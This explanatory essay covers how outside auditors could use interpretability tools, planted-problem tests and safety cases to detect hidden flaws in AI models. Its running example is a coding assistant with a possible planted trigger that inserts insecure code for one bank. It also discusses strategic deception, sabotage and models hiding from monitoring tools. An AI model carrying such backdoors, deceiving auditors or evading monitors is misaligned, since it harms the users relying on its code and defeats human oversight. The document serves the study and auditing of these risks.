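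Most leads could be wrong. Suppose 5 percent of coding assistants insert flaws for some customer, and a tool flags 75 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 assistants, the tool would flag 375 of the 500 that insert flaws and 950 of the 9,500 that don't. Only 28 percent of the flagged assistants would be ones that insert flaws.

The auditor could follow up each alarm by comparing the bank's programs with those of other customers. Suppose this check reveals the flaw in 80 percent of flawed assistants and wrongly reports a flaw in 1 of every 1,000 sound ones. It would confirm 300 of the 375 real problems and about one of the 950 false alarms. Checking the same dictionary again would be a poor substitute, because it could repeat the original mistake.

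### Showing what caused it

To explain one flawed program, the map needs to cover only the features and connections that produced it. But it has to cover them well, because an attribution graph that ends in a large error term leaves the cause unknown.

Barez and colleagues propose three scores for testing such an explanation:

necessity = 1 − (behaviour with the proposed parts disabled / normal behaviour)

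sufficiency = behaviour with only those parts working normally / normal behaviour

specificity = effect on this behaviour / total effect on this and comparison behaviours

Suppose the assistant puts flaws in 80 percent of the bank's programs. If disabling a group of features reduces this by 72 percentage points, to 8 percent, their necessity is 72 / 80, or 0.9. If the rate is 60 percent when only those features work normally, their sufficiency is 60 / 80, or 0.75. If disabling them also changes the error rate in other customers' programs by 18 percentage points, their specificity is 72 / (72 + 18), or 0.8. The survey recommends comparing necessity and sufficiency with the results for the same number of randomly chosen parts.

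High scores would show that these features help produce the flaw, but not why the assistant has them. The auditor may think two explanations are equally likely: somebody planted a trigger, or the assistant copied the bank's old code. To test this, the auditor could remove the bank's name and leave the old code in place. If the flaw would disappear 95 percent of the time with a trigger and 10 percent of the time with copying, seeing it disappear would raise the probability of a trigger from 50 to about 90 percent.

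Even then, it's possible that nobody planted the trigger deliberately. The assistant might have learned from public documents about the bank to associate it with weak security. To find out, the auditor would have to examine the training data and saved versions of the model, so even a complete map of the finished assistant might not be enough.

### What a clean result proves

Using the same detection and false alarm rates, we can also calculate how likely a problem is after the tool finds nothing. The miss rate is 25 percent, the share of flawed assistants on which the tool raises no alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a problem after a clean result is:

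P(problem | nothing found) = (prior × miss rate) / (prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × (1 − false alarm rate))

= (0.05 × 0.25) / (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.014

A clean result lowers the probability from 5 percent before the audit (the prior) to about 1.4 percent. That is progress, but it might not be enough for a bank.

To reduce the probability of a problem after a clean result from 1.4 to 0.1 percent, the tool would need to detect at least about 98.3 percent of problems. Eliminating all false alarms would only reduce it to 1.3 percent.

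Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99 percent of strategically deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. Researchers measured those rates on answers they already knew to be deceptive, but an auditor needs the rate for deception that nobody has recognised yet. The upper end of the range would be good enough if it applied to whole models and to every kind of deception.

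### How many planted problems it would take

The usual way to measure a miss rate is to plant problems and see how many the auditor finds. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of finding all of n planted problems is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1.7 percent and 175 problems, this probability is about 0.05. If the auditor finds all 175, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is at most 1.7 percent. If the auditor misses one, the same claim requires about 280 planted problems.

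The required number depends heavily on the prior:

| Probability of a problem before the audit | After a clean result with 75% detection | Detection needed to reach 0.1% | Planted problems needed, all found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 91% | About 33 |
| 5% | 1.4% | 98.3% | About 175 |
| 20% | 6.5% | 99.6% | About 830 |

Nobody has good statistics on how often AI models have serious hidden problems, so auditors have to use their judgement to estimate how likely such a problem is before they use a tool. Two auditors could therefore agree on a tool's accuracy and still disagree about whether its clean result is good enough.

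Existing tests are much smaller. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of audits that use steering, reports a rule that detected all 18 planted cases and flagged none of the six clean ones. That result is still compatible with a true miss rate of 15 percent. It is also weaker evidence because an earlier version of the rule had detected only 6 of the 18, and the researchers tested the revised version on the same cases.

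AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If each model were an independent test, an auditor that identified the behaviour in all 56 could claim a miss rate of at most about 5 percent. If models with the same behaviour are so alike that they should count as one test, that limit rises to 19 percent. No tool in the study came close to identifying them all.

The planted problems also have to resemble real ones. Suppose a tool misses 1 percent of problems that come from short, narrow training and 40 percent of those that develop gradually. If real problems are evenly divided between the two kinds, the tool misses 20.5 percent of them. But if 175 planted problems all came from narrow training, the tool would still have about a 17 percent chance of finding every one. This concern applies to AuditBench, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted all of its problems through narrow training.

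### When two methods miss the same things

Auditors could try to reach a low miss rate by combining several mediocre methods. Suppose each misses 25 percent of problems, and that 10 percent of all problems are invisible to every method, perhaps because no test request contains the trigger. The combination then does much worse than it would if the misses were independent:

| Number of methods | Miss rate if misses are independent | Miss rate if 10% of problems are invisible to all |
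|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 10.1% |

In the right-hand column, the fourth method adds almost nothing, and no number of further methods could bring the rate below 10 percent. A sparse autoencoder, a probe and a behavioural test will all miss the flaw if the auditor runs them on the same 1,000 requests and none of those requests mentions the bank.

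Looking inside the model helps most when it does not depend on the requests used to test the model. For example, comparing the model's weights before and after a stage of training might reveal a change that no request had triggered. To find out whether two methods complement each other, researchers would have to run both on the same planted problems and report how many both missed, which separate success rates don't show.

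### Proposed standards for interpretability claims

The three scores for testing a cause belong to causal validity, one of five dimensions on which Barez and colleagues want researchers to evaluate every interpretability method. The others are:

- Attribution faithfulness: whether the parts that a method ranks as important really have large effects.
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour or the activations the explanation accounts for.
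- Stability: whether the result survives a new random seed, different settings or a rewording of the input.
- Human interpretability: whether people understand the model better with the explanation than without it.

For an auditor, the most useful test of an explanation may be whether it helps people predict what the model will do. Researchers show people an explanation, ask them to predict the model's behavior on new inputs, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had no explanation. If people with the explanation predict the model's flaws correctly 70 percent of the time and people without it do so 65 percent of the time, the explanation has improved accuracy by only 5 percentage points, however convincing it looks. A similar test measures whether an explanation helps people fix errors.

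The survey recommends that researchers report all five dimensions, along with failures and comparisons with simpler methods. It acknowledges that this would take a lot of resources and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary. Its scores mostly suit findings of presence and cause, because they start from an already specified behaviour. For example, one completeness score takes the inputs that show the behaviour and measures the share on which the identified parts have a meaningful effect. A high score for insecure code would not show how often the method misses problems that nobody has named.

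Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, examine how outsiders can check such claims. Their main example is two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. An auditor who had read only one of the first two could have reported the wrong cause with apparently good evidence.

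One proposal is an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. A person checking a dictionary feature, for instance, would measure its recall and test whether absorption explained the cases it missed. The proposal also includes tracing each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, so that a reader could see what else fails if one of them is wrong.

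Biology has had something similar since 2001, when researchers agreed on the minimum information to report for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. The paper, which shares several authors with the survey, does not offer a finished standard. It warns that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour and that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested it in practice. Better reporting would also make it easier to combine evidence from small studies, which an auditor would need to do to collect 175 comparable planted problems.

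Seth and Sankarapu set pass marks for the three kinds of evidence in their proposed pilot scheme, and developers could not negotiate lower ones. In their biological weapons example, the probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, and disabling the components responsible would have to reduce refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations.

The AUROC of 0.95 required of the probe is less demanding than it sounds. If the probe's scores for the two kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that just meets it would detect about 85 percent of cases with false alarms on 10 percent of the rest, but only half of cases with false alarms on 1 percent. The scheme sensibly relies on agreement between the three kinds of evidence, but it would still need evidence that they don't fail together.

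### Safety cases built on interpretability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), published by Anthropic, outlines how interpretability might support such an argument. ASL-4 is Anthropic's label for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own.

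In the interpretability sketch, developers would use sparse autoencoders or similar methods to find features for concepts such as deception and harmful plans. They would monitor these features while people used the model. They would also steer the model's belief about whether it was being tested, to see whether its behaviour changed. To check the method, one team would train models to misbehave in specific situations and another would try to catch them.

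Under a strict rule in the sketch, the developer would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one if the most worrying features activated more than a handful of times in use. Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asks how anyone would find such features. They must almost never activate in ordinary use, or the rule would force the developer to withdraw every model. But software can't label a feature without examples of it activating.

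Grosse acknowledged that the features in the sketch might not separate harmful situations from harmless ones, and that the deliberately misaligned models might be unrealistic. A model might also come to hide from the tools. Grosse considered this implausible but accepted that a real safety case would have to justify this judgment. Grosse concluded that none of the three sketches fully succeeded.

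A year later, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that sabotage by the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains that Anthropic had originally planned a different kind of argument, with three largely independent parts showing that the model could not cause a catastrophe, did not intend to, and would be stopped if it tried.

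None of the three was strong enough. Without monitoring, the model could already do considerable harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that it had no lasting hidden intentions, but could not rule out that something in the context might, on rare occasions, push it into acting badly. No leading company had all the monitoring needed to make the remaining part convincing. The final report instead described nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe and used a few dozen smaller claims to argue that each was unlikely.

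This approach requires less of interpretability, because a probe might make one of the nine routes less likely without anyone having to list all the model's features. Bowman said the work had revealed places where an interpretability method the company had not prioritised could make the argument much stronger. But someone then has to show that the nine routes cover the serious dangers, and a map of the model's features could help with this only if it revealed a route nobody had thought of.

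Google DeepMind has tried to argue for safety from a model's capabilities, without making a claim about its intentions. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and a good understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and used behavioural tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. This argument does not need a map, but it weakens as models become more capable.

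### Proofs based on how a model works

All the calculations above depend on samples, which may be unrepresentative. A mathematical proof would remove this uncertainty. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes such proofs easier.

Researchers trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. The researchers examined one in detail and found that its attention component gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the input contains 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, 50 gets about 77 percent of the attention and becomes the answer.

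Anyone can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers used their explanation to avoid most of this work:

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Divide the network into parts and check each part exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
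| Also use the explanation of how it compares and copies numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest proof in the table took tens of millions of times fewer calculations than checking every input, but its guarantee was much weaker. A proof has to cover the case where the unexplained parts do as much damage as possible, whereas a normal ablation replaces them with typical values. Suppose ten parts can each shift the right answer's lead by up to 0.2. Random shifts of that size would usually add up to about 0.6, but in the worst case they add up to 2. If the right answer leads by 1, the network will usually be correct, but the proof cannot guarantee it.

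This problem grows with each additional component, and Gross and colleagues identify it as a key obstacle. A frontier language model has far more components than their one-layer network, and large parts of it are unexplained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests a more immediate use for such proofs, which is grading explanations. An accurate, simple explanation should lead to a stronger guarantee with less calculation, so researchers could compare two explanations without relying on which sounds better.

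Even a strong guarantee of this kind might not be enough to answer the auditor's question. An average accuracy of 99.92 percent allows errors on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and those errors could all share one trigger. The method can use measures other than accuracy, but somebody has to define the measure and the range of inputs precisely. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody has a complete formal definition of insecure code, let alone deception.

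### Whether a partial map and behavioural tests are enough together

To show that a problem is absent, an audit as a whole needs a low miss rate. The map does not have to be complete, because behavioural tests could cover some of its gaps. Its usefulness depends on how well it works on the problems those tests miss.

Suppose behavioural tests catch 75 percent of problems. To bring the combined miss rate down to 1.7 percent, the map would have to reveal about 93 percent of the problems the tests miss. A map that reveals 90 percent of all problems might fall far short of that, because the problems it reveals may be mostly easy ones that the tests also catch. If it revealed only 60 percent of the problems the tests miss, the combined miss rate would be 10 percent.

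Combining the methods does not reduce the number of problems auditors would have to plant either. To show that the map finds 93 percent of what the behavioural tests miss, the map would have to find all of about 43 problems that those tests had missed. The tests would miss only a quarter of planted problems, so auditors would have to plant about 172, nearly the same number as before.

*Pando* (2026) gives some evidence about when it helps to look inside a model. It describes models built to explain their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the models questions worked at least as well as every white-box method. White-box access helped only when a method isolated the features that mattered to the decision, and most methods did not. The study gave both kinds of method the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. Auditors should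 do the same before crediting a map with a discovery.

A partial map is most promising for models that do not explain themselves honestly. Its miss rate is also hardest to measure for these models, because the problems planted to test it would have to include realistic dishonesty. A partial map combined with behavioural tests can already be enough to show that a problem is present or to identify its cause. It could in principle be enough to show that a problem is absent, but no published test has shown that it is.

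### What outside auditors would need

The access an outside auditor needs depends on the finding. An auditor may be able to confirm that the coding assistant inserts flaws just by sending it requests and reading the programs it writes. Investigating the cause requires access to the model's activations, the ability to restart the model partway through a task, and often the training data and earlier versions of the model.

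Auditors would also have to plant problems in copies of the model under audit to measure a miss rate, since results from a small open model might not apply to it. Training about 175 copies of a leading model would be expensive. The people looking for the problems must not know which ones others have planted. A developer could train the copies itself, but it should not choose only problems that its own tools can find.

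Developers worry about leaks, so Seth and Sankarapu suggest giving auditors access through a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the weights sealed. The auditor would repeat the developer's experiments there within a fixed limit on computing, such as one day on a single high-end chip, and publish the result even if the experiments failed. Seth and Sankarapu consider this feasible for some tests on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Full experiments on models with more than 400 billion weights are not yet feasible, and developers may not want to share versions from before safety training.

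Auditors' access has varied considerably. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft and answered requests for more evidence. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Jurkovic and colleagues then had to base their October review on Anthropic's internal report alone, but they expected different terms in future.

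That month, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). SE Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that such an arrangement would not provide real oversight, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A better map would not answer these objections, because they concern who controls the audit.

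More access also does not guarantee that others can check the result. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

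The bank that uses the coding assistant has even less evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that businesses would benefit from safety cases for the models they build on, but that leading developers do not provide them. Barrett and colleagues also want the people who approve a system to show that they can explain the safety argument, challenge it and predict how the system will behave. A long document, possibly written by an AI system, does not show that anybody understands it.

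For a finding of absence, the bank would need to know how many problems the auditors planted, how they chose them, how many they missed and what they assumed about the risk beforehand. It would not need the labels of a billion features. Developers could probably publish these details of the audit without revealing how their models work.
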